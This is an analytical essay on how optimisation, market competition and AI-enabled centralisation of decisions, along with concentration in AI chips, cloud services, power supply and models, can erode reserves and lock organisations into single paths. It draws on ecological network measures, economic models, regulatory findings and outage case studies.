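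Dividing control among many people does not necessarily remove the problem. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) split the forest among self-interested owners. As the number of owners grew, the forest became more uniform, its protection matched the pattern of sparks less closely, and the distribution of fire sizes developed a heavier tail. The forest was still quite robust, partly because neighbouring owners ended up cooperating. In the hundred-hospitals example, independence had only benefits, because one hospital's bad choice did not harm the others. But fires spread, so an owner who saves money on firebreaks also puts the neighbours at risk.

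### Spare routes in a network

Ecologists have tried to measure how much reserve a system has. Ulanowicz, Goerner and colleagues (2009), in *Quantifying sustainability*, treat an ecosystem as a network of flows, such as the carbon that passes from prey to predator. Write *Tᵢⱼ* for the flow from *i* to *j*, *Oᵢ* for everything leaving *i*, *Iⱼ* for everything entering *j*, and *T* for the sum of all flows. They define two quantities:

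Ascendency = Σ *Tᵢⱼ* log₂(*Tᵢⱼ* *T* / (*Oᵢ* *Iⱼ*))

Reserve = −Σ *Tᵢⱼ* log₂(*Tᵢⱼ*² / (*Oᵢ* *Iⱼ*))

Ascendency is high when a network is busy and you can predict a lot about where something goes from where it starts. Reserve is high when something could go several ways from the same starting point. The two add up to the network's total capacity for development.

Suppose a port sends a hospital 30 crates of supplies a day, all through a warehouse. Each crate makes two journeys, so the flows add up to 60 crates a day.

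| Warehouses in use | Ascendency | Reserve | Ascendency as share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, with equal shares | 60 | 95.1 | 39% |
| Two, with equal shares | 60 | 60.0 | 50% |
| Two, with 90% and 10% | 60 | 28.1 | 68% |
| One | 60 | 0 | 100% |

The hospital gets its 30 crates in every row, so a manager cannot judge the reserve from daily deliveries. Closing a warehouse saves rent, but the lost reserve becomes noticeable only when the remaining warehouse floods.

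Ulanowicz and colleagues trace carbon from prawns to alligators through turtles, large fish and snakes in the cypress wetlands of south Florida. They illustrate their point with two extreme changes that they did not observe in the wetland. In the first, fish, the most efficient route, displace turtles and snakes. Total flow would rise from 102.6 to 121.8 milligrams of carbon per square metre per year and ascendency would almost double, from 53.9 to 100.3, but the reserve would drop from 121.3 to zero. A virus that killed the fish would then cut off the alligators' supply. In the second, the fish die while turtles and snakes are still present. Those two might take over most of the flow, which would fall only to 99.7, though the reserve would shrink to 68.2.

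It is much harder to establish how much reserve is enough. They suggest that ascendency should be about 46 percent of capacity, which in the warehouse example lies between the values for two and three equal routes. The figure is the centre of the range in which real ecosystem networks fall, but they set one edge of that range arbitrarily. More detailed networks tend to give lower values, so the proper figure may be lower. If so, a manager who relied on 46 percent would get the warning too late. They also leave open whether the analysis applies to economies at all.

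The evidence does not suggest that economies have generally become too efficient. *Quantifying the sustainability of economic resource networks* applies the same approach to six networks, including trade in oil, trade in iron and steel, and foreign direct investment. A comparison with ecosystems suggests that these networks could become more efficient without becoming less robust. However, like the effective number of suppliers, the measure leaves out unused alternatives. It counts only routes that carry something, so an empty warehouse kept ready for use adds nothing to the measured reserve.

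### Is optimisation itself to blame?

One could object that these are examples of bad optimisation. The hospital that dropped method B after one failure was short-sighted. Ten more trials would lose it about five successful days if B never worked, whereas staying with A would lose about a hundred in every thousand if B works 60 percent of the time. A planner who expected to schedule operations for years would keep testing. Similarly, a council that valued its paper procedure would not cut it merely because it raised costs.

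Newman and colleagues replaced the forester who maximises average yield with a risk-averse one, who minds each extra loss more as the fire gets bigger. In a forest of 128 by 128 cells, average yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 with one degree of risk aversion and to 0.888 with a stronger one, but very large fires became much rarer and the loss of the whole forest became impossible. This weakens the claim in *Complexity and robustness* (2002) that highly structured design and "robust yet fragile" behaviour are inevitably intertwined, because at least in this model, a designer can avoid the worst of the fragility by giving up a little yield.

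Caution may require a larger sacrifice elsewhere, as Newman and colleagues acknowledge. They demonstrate that the cautious forest is protected against large fires when the forester already knows the distribution of sparks, but they only conjecture that it copes better when that distribution changes or a firebreak fails. A council choosing software has no such distribution for what it may want in eight years, and it cannot sensibly weight an alternative that nobody has thought of.

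Optimisation need not destroy alternatives. An optimiser keeps them when its objective gives them enough value, or when someone forbids it to touch them. Otherwise, it treats the resources they use as a reason to remove them. Someone therefore has to notice the alternatives, argue for them and defend them every year against savings that are easy to measure, but they can be lost without anyone deciding to give them up. Even a well-designed objective should allow some alternatives to go, since keeping all of them would use more resources than their value justifies.

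### What competition rewards

If competition favoured organisations that keep alternatives, nobody would need to design objectives so carefully, because short-sighted organisations would go out of business. March's analysis gives some support for the idea that competition favours keeping alternatives. He considers a firm whose performance varies from one occasion to the next and asks how often it will beat all its rivals. Only average performance matters against a single rival, but variability helps against many, because the winner is usually a firm that did exceptionally well.

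A firm of average quality that performs exactly the same every time will rarely come first against ten rivals whose results vary around the same average. It wins only if all ten perform below average, which happens once in 1,024 contests, whereas a firm whose results varied as much as its rivals' would win one in eleven. To win that often without varying, it would have to be about 0.8 standard deviations better than its rivals. But it also comes last only once in 1,024 contests.

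A race for a large prize rewards firms that try something unusual, while a contest to avoid coming last rewards reliability. Hospital managers mostly compete to avoid coming last, since the hospital at the bottom of the league table gets an inspection and the one at the top gets little more than praise. March thought in 1991 that computers would often improve the reliability of decisions faster than their average quality, which would help an organisation avoid last place but might hurt its chance of coming first. Even a race for first place may preserve variety only for a while, because the alternatives disappear if the losers close and everyone else adopts the winner's method.

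Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, expect competitive pressure to cut costs and delays to make organisations send more of their decisions to the cheapest system that is good enough. They also expect organisations to reduce human review, because it takes time and adds to the wage bill. Each task the system handles makes it fit better with the work around it, so it is given more tasks. This is plausible, but the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, which Shu and Wei do not test against data.

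Whether a firm can keep a reserve under competition depends largely on how often crises occur. Suppose a reserve costs a firm 2 percent of its revenue every year and helps only in a crisis that has a one-in-thirty chance of happening in any year. The chance of ten years without a crisis is (29/30)¹⁰, or about 71 percent. In most decades, then, the firm bears the higher costs without any benefit, and a leaner rival may drive it out of business before a crisis arrives. Newman and colleagues raise the possibility that evolution works similarly, with selection favouring high average yield in the short run and cautious designs over much longer periods.

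A firm that keeps little in reserve may not bear all the losses from a crisis. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyses an agent with limited liability, which stops when its resources run out and so has no reason to count losses after that point. The person it works for may still bear those losses. The city's software vendor is in a similar position. If its system fails badly enough, the vendor can go bankrupt and owe nothing further, while the twelve hospitals still have patients to treat. Competition between such vendors will favour keeping reserves only if customers pay for them in advance or a regulator requires them.

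## Why might AI move decisions to the centre?

For most of the last century, a council that wanted one office to run twelve hospitals would have faced the practical objection that the office could not know enough. Friedrich Hayek made the general version of this objection in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing against fellow economists who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy.

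Hayek accepted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper makes a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. Someone else knows of an idle machine, or of surplus stock that could fill a gap when a supplier fails. The hospital clerk who remembered which surgeon always overran had this kind of knowledge. People would have to turn it into statistics to send it to a central office, and statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality, though a decision may depend on those differences. Circumstances also change from day to day, so Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should decide.

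The person on the spot also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, and Hayek thought prices supplied it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users all over the world use less of it, although hardly any know why. Hospitals in a public system have no such signal, so when one runs out of beds, somebody has to coordinate it with the other eleven. Hayek's argument is therefore stronger for a market than within an organisation, where people need a centre for some things even though it knows less than they do.

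### Making local knowledge portable

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig consider transformative AI, which they define as AI that can do all the cognitive work people do. They expect it to weaken Hayek's objection in two ways.

First, AI can turn tacit knowledge, which people use without being able to write it down, into data that an organisation can copy and move. A system trained on ten years of operating-theatre records could estimate how long each surgeon takes, and the council could use that estimate anywhere in the city. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to software that extracts the working habits of skilled staff from transcripts, and to patterns in data that no person could list. Walmart's analysts can now use its sales data to find out which customer loves peppermint ice cream, something a local shopkeeper once knew better than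 any distant executive.

Second, AI lets a headquarters use more information. Even if every clerk's knowledge had reached the council in writing, nobody there could have read it all before the next day's operations. Language models can process hundreds of pages at once and search much larger collections for relevant material.

### When central ownership pays

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then model the choice between central and local ownership. A headquarters works with two café managers, and either it owns both cafés or each manager owns her own. Everyone first puts in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning what people in the neighbourhood like to eat. They then run the cafés and divide the proceeds.

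The division follows the *Shapley value*, a rule that pays each party the average of what it adds over every order in which the parties could join. Ownership affects how much a manager adds, and so how hard she tries. Two quantities describe the difference:

- The *coordination gain*, λ, is the number of times more productive extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together instead of one.
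- *Local autonomy*, α, is the share of her extra effort's product that a manager could still obtain with her own café if she worked without headquarters. It runs from 0 to 1.

Three parties can join in six orders. In the table, a manager's extra effort produces 1 when she works with headquarters and only her own café.

| When the manager joins | Orders (of six) | Headquarters owns both cafés | Each manager owns her café |
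|---|---|---|---|
| Before headquarters | 3 | 0 | α |
| After headquarters, before the other manager | 1 | λ | 1 |
| Last | 2 | Same under both | Same under both |

The orders that differ add up to λ under central ownership and 1 + 3α under local ownership, so a manager has more reason to try hard under central ownership if λ exceeds 1 + 3α. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to try hard when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is better overall whenever this condition holds. If α is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6, so coordination has to make effort more than 60 percent more productive, while any gain from coordination is enough if α is 0.

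In Hayek's case, a manager cannot pass on her knowledge, so headquarters gets no use from the other café's ovens while the other manager is absent. The λ in the table becomes 1, and local ownership is better whenever α is above zero. Once AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own it along with the ovens, and the first comparison applies again.

Now suppose that there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about only *K* of them. If the managers are alike, central ownership is better when

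λ > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

For ten cafés with α at 0.2, the threshold depends on *K* as follows:

| Cafés that headquarters can process | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.22 |
| 5 | 2.49 |
| 8 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1.24 |

A chain with a λ of 1.5 fails the test when headquarters can handle eight cafés and passes when it can handle all ten. Better information processing can therefore make central ownership worthwhile even if the cafés and their customers haven't changed.

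The change in a real chain would probably be more gradual. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig compare only two arrangements, one where headquarters owns as much as it can and one where the managers do. A headquarters that could handle five cafés might take over only those five, or it might set prices for all ten and let the managers choose their own staff.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership can still be better when λ is below the threshold, for example if headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. A manager then has less direct incentive to learn about her neighbourhood than she would as an owner, so the chain may lose some of the knowledge it would need to run its cafés separately, even though it gains overall.

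The conditions also cover efficiency but not reversibility. The model ends when the parties divide the proceeds, so it leaves out the possibility that the chain later wants its independent managers back. The city's council could have met the conditions when it signed its software contract and still had no alternatives in year eight.

AI could also help café managers do more without headquarters, for example by handling their accounts, ordering and marketing. If that raised α from 0.2 to 0.6, the threshold for two cafés would rise from 1.6 to 2.8. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that moving headquarters' knowledge to the cafés can make decentralisation feasible where it was not before, but they expect centralisation where the units depend heavily on one another. They do not estimate λ or α for any actual firm, so the model shows what the answer depends on but does not settle it.

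### Evidence from shops

Retailers started to centralise decisions long before modern AI. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to favour, when to call in extra staff and when to hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, a co-founder, said that a shop manager's responsibility was "to execute the plan – not to plan".

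In 1987 Walmart began linking its stores by satellite to its head office in Bentonville, Arkansas, which let staff there follow sales of individual products as they happened. In 1991 it introduced a system that produced a separate restocking order for each store. Managers at head office decided what each store would sell and how much of it.

Besides these cases, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to a broader rise in market concentration. The four largest retailers' share of the US market rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Across American private industry, the equivalent share has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. In earlier work with other co-authors, Brynjolfsson found that firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow larger.

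The two company histories show that central control of shops can work, even with 1980s computers. They don't show how often it works, because both companies are famous successes. The market figures are weaker evidence, because most of the rise predates modern AI and the link with technology is only a correlation. Large firms can afford more computers, and a chain may also grow because it can bargain harder with manufacturers.

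Market share also does not measure who makes decisions inside a firm. If ten chains each make every decision at head office, their shop managers lose their discretion, but the market still has ten planners. Even in retail, a four-firm share of exactly 40 percent could mean an effective number of retailers anywhere from about 6 to 25, depending on how unequal their market shares are. The most unequal case would still be just below the US merger guidelines' threshold for a highly concentrated market.

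Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also mention a trial in which Anthropic had a version of its Claude model make every key decision for a small online shop. The model made some absurd choices and no profit. It dates from early 2025, so its failure is a poor guide to what current models could do.

### What keeps decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig discuss several forces that work against centralisation. AI systems trained on past records handle common cases well but can fail on rare ones, where a person on the spot may do better. Distance causes delay, so a rover on Mars has to act without waiting for instructions from Earth. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so whoever meets an unforeseen event, whether a person or an AI agent, needs the authority to respond. Laws on competition, privacy and professional licensing can also require separate firms or human decision-makers. People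 may also want a human judge in court or a human pilot at take-off, however good the machine is.

The two economists expect such cases to make up a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. That seems right for rare cases, if the systems learn to generalise from fewer examples. Communication delay may be permanent, but it protects few ordinary jobs, since a message crosses a city far faster than a hospital can change its rota. Better technology does not remove law and preference, however. A legislature can keep requiring a doctor to approve each operating list for as long as voters agree.

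They add that local decisions may have an advantage in turbulent periods, when people need to react quickly to what they see around them. If so, a firm that centralised in calm years would have few staff used to exercising local judgement when it most needed it.

A model by Alex Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, puts a limit on how far AI can thin out management. Each worker takes up some of a manager's time. AI can remove the routine part, but a remainder goes on consequential decisions whose alternatives nobody can cheaply try out before committing. If *c*₀ is the share of a manager's time that each worker takes up without AI, *f* is the part that AI cannot remove, and *x* measures how much effective AI the firm has, then each worker takes up

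*c* = *f* + (*c*₀ − *f*)/(1 + *x*)

and a manager can supervise at most 1/*c* workers. Suppose that *c*₀ is 10 percent and *f* is 2 percent. Without AI a manager can supervise 10 people. With *x* at 9 she can supervise about 36, and no amount of AI takes her past 50. If *f* were zero, the same *x* would let her supervise 100 and there would be no upper limit.

Farach assumes that the remainder exists and has not measured it in any firm. If it does exist, it covers the kind of choice that can close a path, such as the council's choice of a single vendor, so people would still make those choices, but far fewer of them would do so. A firm with 10,000 workers would need 1,000 front-line managers if each managed ten workers, but only 200 if each managed fifty. Those 200 would make all the consequential decisions that 1,000 used to share.

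### What firms have done so far

Some executives want to centralise much more than shops with central ordering do. In *From Hierarchy to Intelligence*, Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha propose rebuilding Block, the payments company Dorsey runs, around an AI system that coordinates its work. They claim such a system can maintain "a continuously updated model of an entire business", as quoted in the trade publication Payments Dive. Hayek thought no single mind could have such a model of a whole economy, though a company is much smaller. The investment firm Sequoia Capital, in *Jack Dorsey*, describes the design as a circle with AI at the centre and people at the edge.

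Jacqueline Munis (2026) reported in Fortune that Dorsey had cut Block's staff by 40 percent only weeks before the essay appeared. Both men have an interest in the plan's success, since Botha sits on Block's board and his firm, Sequoia, invested in the company. The essay is evidence of what they intend, but it is too early to know whether the company will run well this way. Fortune (2026) reported in June that removing management layers was still far from mainstream and mostly confined to technology-minded companies.

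Larger studies have produced mixed results. In *Corporate Hierarchy*, Michael Ewens and Xavier Giroud (2025) used online résumés to track job moves within more than 3,100 US public firms. They used these moves to infer how jobs ranked, then grouped jobs of similar rank into layers. The average firm had ten layers, and firms had fewer after they adopted AI. In *Firm hierarchy and emerging technologies*, Fabio Pieri, Ali Tariq and Massimiliano Vatiero (2026) studied Italian firms between 2014 and 2021 and found that those investing in technologies such as connected sensors, cloud computing and big-data analysis added layers. Each manager in these firms also supervised fewer people than in firms that did not invest. Few of these investments resemble today's AI, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

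The number of layers of management in a firm does not show who makes the decisions. When a firm removes a layer of managers, their decisions may pass down to the staff or up to the directors. The same AI technology could empower either workers or their supervisors. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) proposes checking whether a firm sends the AI's recommendations to the worker who does the task, and lets her act on them, or to her supervisor.

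*Collaborative Work Management Technologies and Managerial Intensity in U.S. Corporations* suggests that a tool that makes supervision easier should strengthen the hierarchy, while one that reduces the need for supervision should weaken it. Farach cites a 2014 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that information technology decentralised firms while communication technology centralised them. A worker who can look up an answer does not have to ask her boss, but calls and messages make asking easier. AI can both provide answers and ease communication, so a firm could use it to decentralise decisions or to centralise them.

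The most direct evidence on authority comes from factories. Eva Labro, Mark Lang and Jim Omartian studied predictive analytics, which uses plant data to forecast things like demand and breakdowns. The Kenan Institute, a business research centre at the University of North Carolina, reports from their work that factories became more efficient while decision-making moved to the centre. This fits Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction better than any count of management layers does. However, predictive analytics is older and narrower than the AI they have in mind.

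Management does not control all AI use within a firm. Kathryn Bonney, Cory Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that AI spreads through US firms from the bottom as well as the top, and that some workers use it in firms that have not adopted it. These workers may gain independence from head office, even if their AI assistants run on chips and data centres owned by a few distant firms.

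### When local methods disappear

Moving decisions to the centre reduces the number of viable paths only if local ways of doing things disappear along with local authority, and they don't have to. Walmart's head office sent each store its own order, and a council that controlled all twelve hospitals could run different scheduling methods in different places to keep those methods in use and compare them later.

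Walmart's stores stocked different goods, but one system chose the stock for all of them. A central AI scheduler could likewise give twelve hospitals different rotas, each well suited to its patients, while nobody at any of the hospitals could still write one. A society's future options depend less on variety in results than on variety in methods and in the people who can use them.

Central control can also prevent staff from gaining new local knowledge. The clerk learned from scheduling the surgeon's operations that he overran. A central system can keep recording his operating times, probably more accurately than she did. But it has no data on scheduling methods that no hospital uses, and staff without authority to change the schedule cannot try them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model treats knowledge as an asset that headquarters can take over, but Hayek's emphasis on constant change suggests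 that someone also has to keep producing it.

Local authority does not guarantee variety either, because twelve independent hospital managers might all ask the same AI model for advice and receive much the same answer. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how AI can widen a manager's choice by proposing actions that she would otherwise have to work hard to find, and how AI summaries shape what information reaches her. She may keep all her formal powers and still never see an option that the summary left out.

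Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call for tests of whether firms that adopt AI later centralise authority. The tests would be more informative about viable paths if they also counted the methods that staff still use or practise, and the sites that could operate without headquarters. The city could start by switching off one hospital's scheduling system on a planned day and seeing whether staff can get patients to the operating theatre.

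## Is the infrastructure AI runs on closing off alternatives?

Switching off a hospital's AI scheduling system for a day shows whether staff can manage by hand, but not whether the city could buy another AI scheduler on better terms. That depends on the infrastructure the software runs on. The scheduler sends its requests to an AI model, the model runs on specialised chips in a cloud provider's data centre, and the data centre needs a lot of electricity. If any of these layers has only one supplier, a city choosing among twelve scheduling companies has less choice than it seems, because all twelve depend on that supplier.

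*Contestability* is how easily users can leave, replace or challenge the assets through which a technology reaches them. A market with few firms can still be contestable if customers can move cheaply, and a market with many firms can be closed if they all use the same proprietary format. Assessing contestability therefore requires looking beyond market shares to how much money the owners have sunk, how long the equipment lasts and how much a customer has to spend to move.

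### Chips

Several firms design AI chips. Nvidia is the largest seller, and Google and Amazon design their own. Nearly all of them depend on one manufacturer, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), for their most advanced chips. TSMC depends on the Dutch firm ASML for the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. ASML is the only company that sells these machines, however many firms design chips.

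Programmers have been writing code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, since 2007, and a buyer who switches to another company's chips also has to adapt that code before it runs well. Large AI developers can do this work. Google trains its Gemini models on its own chips, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. A hospital could not adapt the code itself, but its model supplier would do it.

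The chips do not last long. Amazon said in its 2024 annual report that it was cutting the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five, partly because AI was developing so fast. An owner that replaces a fifth of its servers each year could switch entirely to another chip supplier within five years without scrapping any working machines. Short-lived equipment is therefore a weak cause of lock-in, but the factories, code and engineers' training last longer. A new factory for leading chips costs well over ten billion dollars.

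Export controls prevent ASML from selling its best machines to China, so the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes AI chips for Huawei with older equipment, which is slower and wastes more chips. China has judged these drawbacks bearable, but most countries could not attempt to make AI chips without ASML's best machines.

### Cloud

The evidence on cloud computing is much better, because the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has investigated it in detail. The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and this spending had grown by nearly 30 percent a year since 2020. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) each supplied between 30 and 40 percent of basic cloud infrastructure (rented processing, storage and networking) across the UK and the European Economic Area. Google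 came third with 5 to 10 percent.

Even the lowest figures in those ranges give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index of at least 1,825, just above the level at which US regulators call a market highly concentrated. The effective number of providers is between 2.9 and 5.5. Ofcom's *Cloud services market study final report* put the two leaders' combined UK share in 2022 at 70 to 80 percent, but that figure also included tools for building software, so comparing the two sets of numbers cannot establish whether concentration has fallen.

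A new provider has to spend heavily on data centres, networks and servers, and it could recover little of that money if it failed. Larger providers also have lower average costs. The CMA found that Microsoft and AWS had earned returns substantially above their cost of capital for years. It calculated that if prices were 5 percent higher than in a well-functioning market, UK customers would pay around £500 million more a year.

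Fewer than 1 percent of customers switch provider in a year. Even if 1 percent did, and every customer were equally likely to move, about 90 percent would still be with their original provider after ten years. This could reflect satisfaction as well as difficulty in leaving. Customers told the CMA that they valued the providers' quality and innovation, but many also thought that the costs of moving outweighed the benefits.

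Some of those costs are *egress fees*, which a provider charges for moving data out of its cloud. Others are technical, because each provider's services have their own features and interfaces, and staff trained on one cloud may know little about another. The CMA concluded that these barriers lock customers into their first choice of provider.

New customers are a useful comparison because they have no provider to switch from. The CMA looked at which providers were winning new customers, along with spending flows and capacity, and expected the concentration to last. Switching costs therefore probably explain only part of it. Scale and a broad range of services would keep the leaders ahead even if switching were free, so lowering switching costs could give customers more freedom without making the market much less concentrated.

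Software can also tie a customer to a cloud. Microsoft sells products that many organisations cannot or will not give up, including the Windows Server operating system and the SQL Server database. The CMA found that Microsoft sometimes charged AWS and Google more for this software than it charged customers of its own cloud. A hospital with fifteen years of records in a Microsoft database could pay more to use a rival cloud even if the rival's machines were cheaper.

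### After the exit fees went

The investigation recommended that the CMA consider designating Microsoft and AWS with "strategic market status" in cloud services, which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board decided in March 2026 to keep negotiating instead. *Actions on cloud and business software* (CMA, 2026) lists what the two firms offered. Both would drop egress fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, and lower the fees for customers who use several clouds. They would also connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

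Many observers had expected the CMA to open a formal cloud investigation, but this appeared to be on hold, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*. The CMA did open an investigation into Microsoft's business software, partly because it had seen no material progress on licensing. In October 2026 it proposed designating Microsoft in that area. Microsoft disagreed and told reporters that all its products were open and worked alongside competing services, according to The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*.

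By then, the CMA reported, both firms had removed all data transfer fees for customers changing provider. It still wanted more done about identity and access management, the systems that check who a user is and what they may do. According to the timeline in its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA asked cloud developers in November for evidence on this and on Kubernetes, open-source software that runs programs across many machines.

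Removing a fee helps only the customers it was stopping. The CMA's *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* gives the example of a customer who looks into the technical work of switching and gives up before considering the fee. If a hundred hospitals think about leaving a cloud provider, the technical work might deter 90 and the fee half of the rest. Abolishing the fee would then raise the number who leave from five to ten. If the technical work deterred only 40, abolishing the fee would raise the number from 30 to 60.

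If few customers leave once exit is free, that would therefore not show that the fees were harmless. Counting how many customers start planning a move and recording why they stop would be more informative. AI coding tools might reduce the technical work of moving, and the CMA expects them to do so at least to some degree.

AI may also strengthen the market leaders' position. In 2025 the CMA found that AI had a limited influence on which cloud provider customers chose, but expected that influence to grow. Less than a year later, the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when organisations buy cloud services. It added that the firms' cloud platforms, AWS and Azure, seemed to capture much of the extra demand from AI, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could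 hamper competition*.

These findings may reflect a real change between 2025 and 2026, or two regulators may have weighed similar evidence differently. ITPro's *AWS says cloud market gatekeeper designation risks ‘deterring European investment and innovation’* reports that AWS disputes the Commission's view and claims that European customers have more choice and lower prices than ever. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission had drafted a decision to bring AWS and Azure under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant platforms.

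### Shared failures

On 20 October 2025 a fault in AWS's northern Virginia region disrupted banks, messaging services and government websites in several countries, including the UK tax authority's. According to AWS, two automated programs were updating the same internet address record for one of its databases, and a timing error left the record empty. Other AWS services relied on that database, so they failed too. Nine days later Microsoft released a faulty configuration of the Azure service that directs users to websites and applications. Customers such as Alaska Airlines had trouble with their online services for hours.

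These are failures of a *monoculture*, where many users rely on the same design or supplier and so fail together. They are evidence of fragility but not of lock-in, because a customer may be free to leave an unreliable provider or unable to leave one that has never failed. To learn about lock-in from an outage, researchers would have to track how many of the affected customers later tried to move, and what stopped the others.

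The CMA argues that customers could cope better with outages if they could easily use more than one cloud. But a second cloud can increase downtime if the customer needs both to be working. Suppose two clouds are each down 0.1 percent of the time, or about nine hours a year, and fail independently. A hospital that keeps its records on one and its login system on the other would have about 17.5 hours of downtime a year. If it could run everything on either cloud and switch instantly, it would have about half a minute.

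A real changeover takes longer than that, and two clouds may depend on the same network or have the same software fault. Still, only the second hospital has a reserve. The CMA found that large customers often use several providers but spend most of their money with one. The others could be working backups, or they could just handle a few unrelated jobs.

### Power

Data centres can narrow a society's choices about energy as well as computing. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that industrial economies had become committed to fossil fuels through increasing returns in technology and institutions. Power companies build plants, cheap electricity encourages people to use more of it, and regulators let the companies earn a return on building more plants. Engineers, lenders and government departments learn to run this system and come to depend on it. A cleaner technology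 then has to compete with this whole system as well as with the cost of a new gas plant.

*Carbon lock-in* is partly due to sunk costs. Suppose electricity from a new gas plant costs $70 per megawatt-hour, with $40 going to fuel and upkeep and $30 to repaying construction costs. A company choosing between new projects would prefer solar panels and batteries that could do the same job for $55. But once it has built the gas plant, it saves only $40 by not running it, so solar and batteries would have to cost less than $40 before replacing the plant made commercial sense.

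A change in the law could close that gap, as it did with Britain's coal wagons. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so in this example a carbon price of just over $40 a tonne would be enough. But building the plant has given the company and its lenders a reason to oppose that price.

In August 2025 Louisiana's Public Service Commission approved three gas plants, with a combined capacity of 2,262 megawatts, that the utility Entergy had proposed to supply a large Meta data centre. Meta's electricity contract runs for 15 years, while gas plants of this kind usually operate for 30 years or more. If Meta left when the contract ended, at least half of the plants' working life would remain, and other customers might have to keep paying for them.

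Meta therefore keeps an option that Entergy's other customers lose. A contract that lasted as long as the plants would share the risk differently, but it would not make the plants easier to close. A short contract helps flexibility only if the assets built for it are also short-lived or useful to someone else.

These plants may well be useful to somebody else. They could replace older coal plants, or run only when there is little wind or sun. They would emit about 6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year if they ran at 80 percent of capacity, and about 1.5 million at 20 percent. Running them at 20 percent is physically easy, but the cost of building them would then be spread over a quarter as much electricity. The approval therefore makes a high-carbon future for Louisiana more likely, but not certain.

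One project also cannot show how much AI affects energy systems in general. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) includes path dependence among the ways AI could indirectly harm the environment. It cites a McKinsey estimate that data-centre demand for power will rise from about 60 gigawatts in 2023 to between 171 and 219 gigawatts in 2030. The study is based on a literature review and six interviews, so it gives reasons to expect lock-in but does not measure it. If demand grows more slowly than McKinsey expects, some of the planned gas plants may never be built, and others may lose their intended customers.

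### Models

Competition among AI models looks different. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the lead changed 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. If AI models have increasing returns like those in Arthur's model, the effect has so far been too weak to keep any of them in front for long.

The best model doesn't necessarily have the most users, however. A hospital might keep the scheduler it bought in 2024 even after the model inside has fallen to fifth place, because changing it would mean retesting every part of the system. The 17 changes could also have been among very few companies. They show that no developer has shut out its rivals, but not how often customers switch developers.

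Epoch AI also estimated that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes its *weights*, the numbers set during training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. If the city's vendor doubled its price, the city could switch to an open model about as good as the best available four months earlier, which would probably be enough for scheduling operations.

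Downloaded open models are the clearest reserve in any of the layers, since developers cannot take them back. The reserve still needs upkeep, because if developers stopped publishing new open models today, the gap between open and closed models would be about 16 months in a year's time. The city would also need chips to run the model and someone who could connect it to the hospital's records.

### Measuring contestability

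Bellanca (2026), in *When Frontiers Do Not Convert*, proposes a single index for layers as different as these. He starts with the assets that AI has to pass through to reach its users, such as a cloud service or a model. Each has a traffic share, *π*, which is the fraction of use that goes through it, and a *corrected concentration*, *κ*, from 0 for a fully open asset to 1 for a closed one. The correction adjusts ordinary market concentration for things like switching costs, contract terms, data portability and the right to inspect the system. Contestability is then

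D = 1 − (π₁κ₁ + π₂κ₂ + … + πₙκₙ)

Suppose the hospitals' AI relies on three assets:

| Asset | Traffic share | Corrected concentration | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Commercial model | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Open-source tools | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.61, so contestability is 0.39. Bellanca also considers assets that a government cannot regulate because a foreign company controls them. If the city can do nothing about the cloud service, opening everything else completely would raise contestability only to 0.52.

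He suggests estimating traffic shares from contracts, cloud bills or usage records. Where these are secret, an analyst can calculate a range for the index. If the cloud's share is between 0.5 and 0.7, and the other two assets divide the rest in the same proportion as before, the index is between 0.34 and 0.44. If the lowest acceptable level were 0.4, the analyst could not tell whether the city met it.

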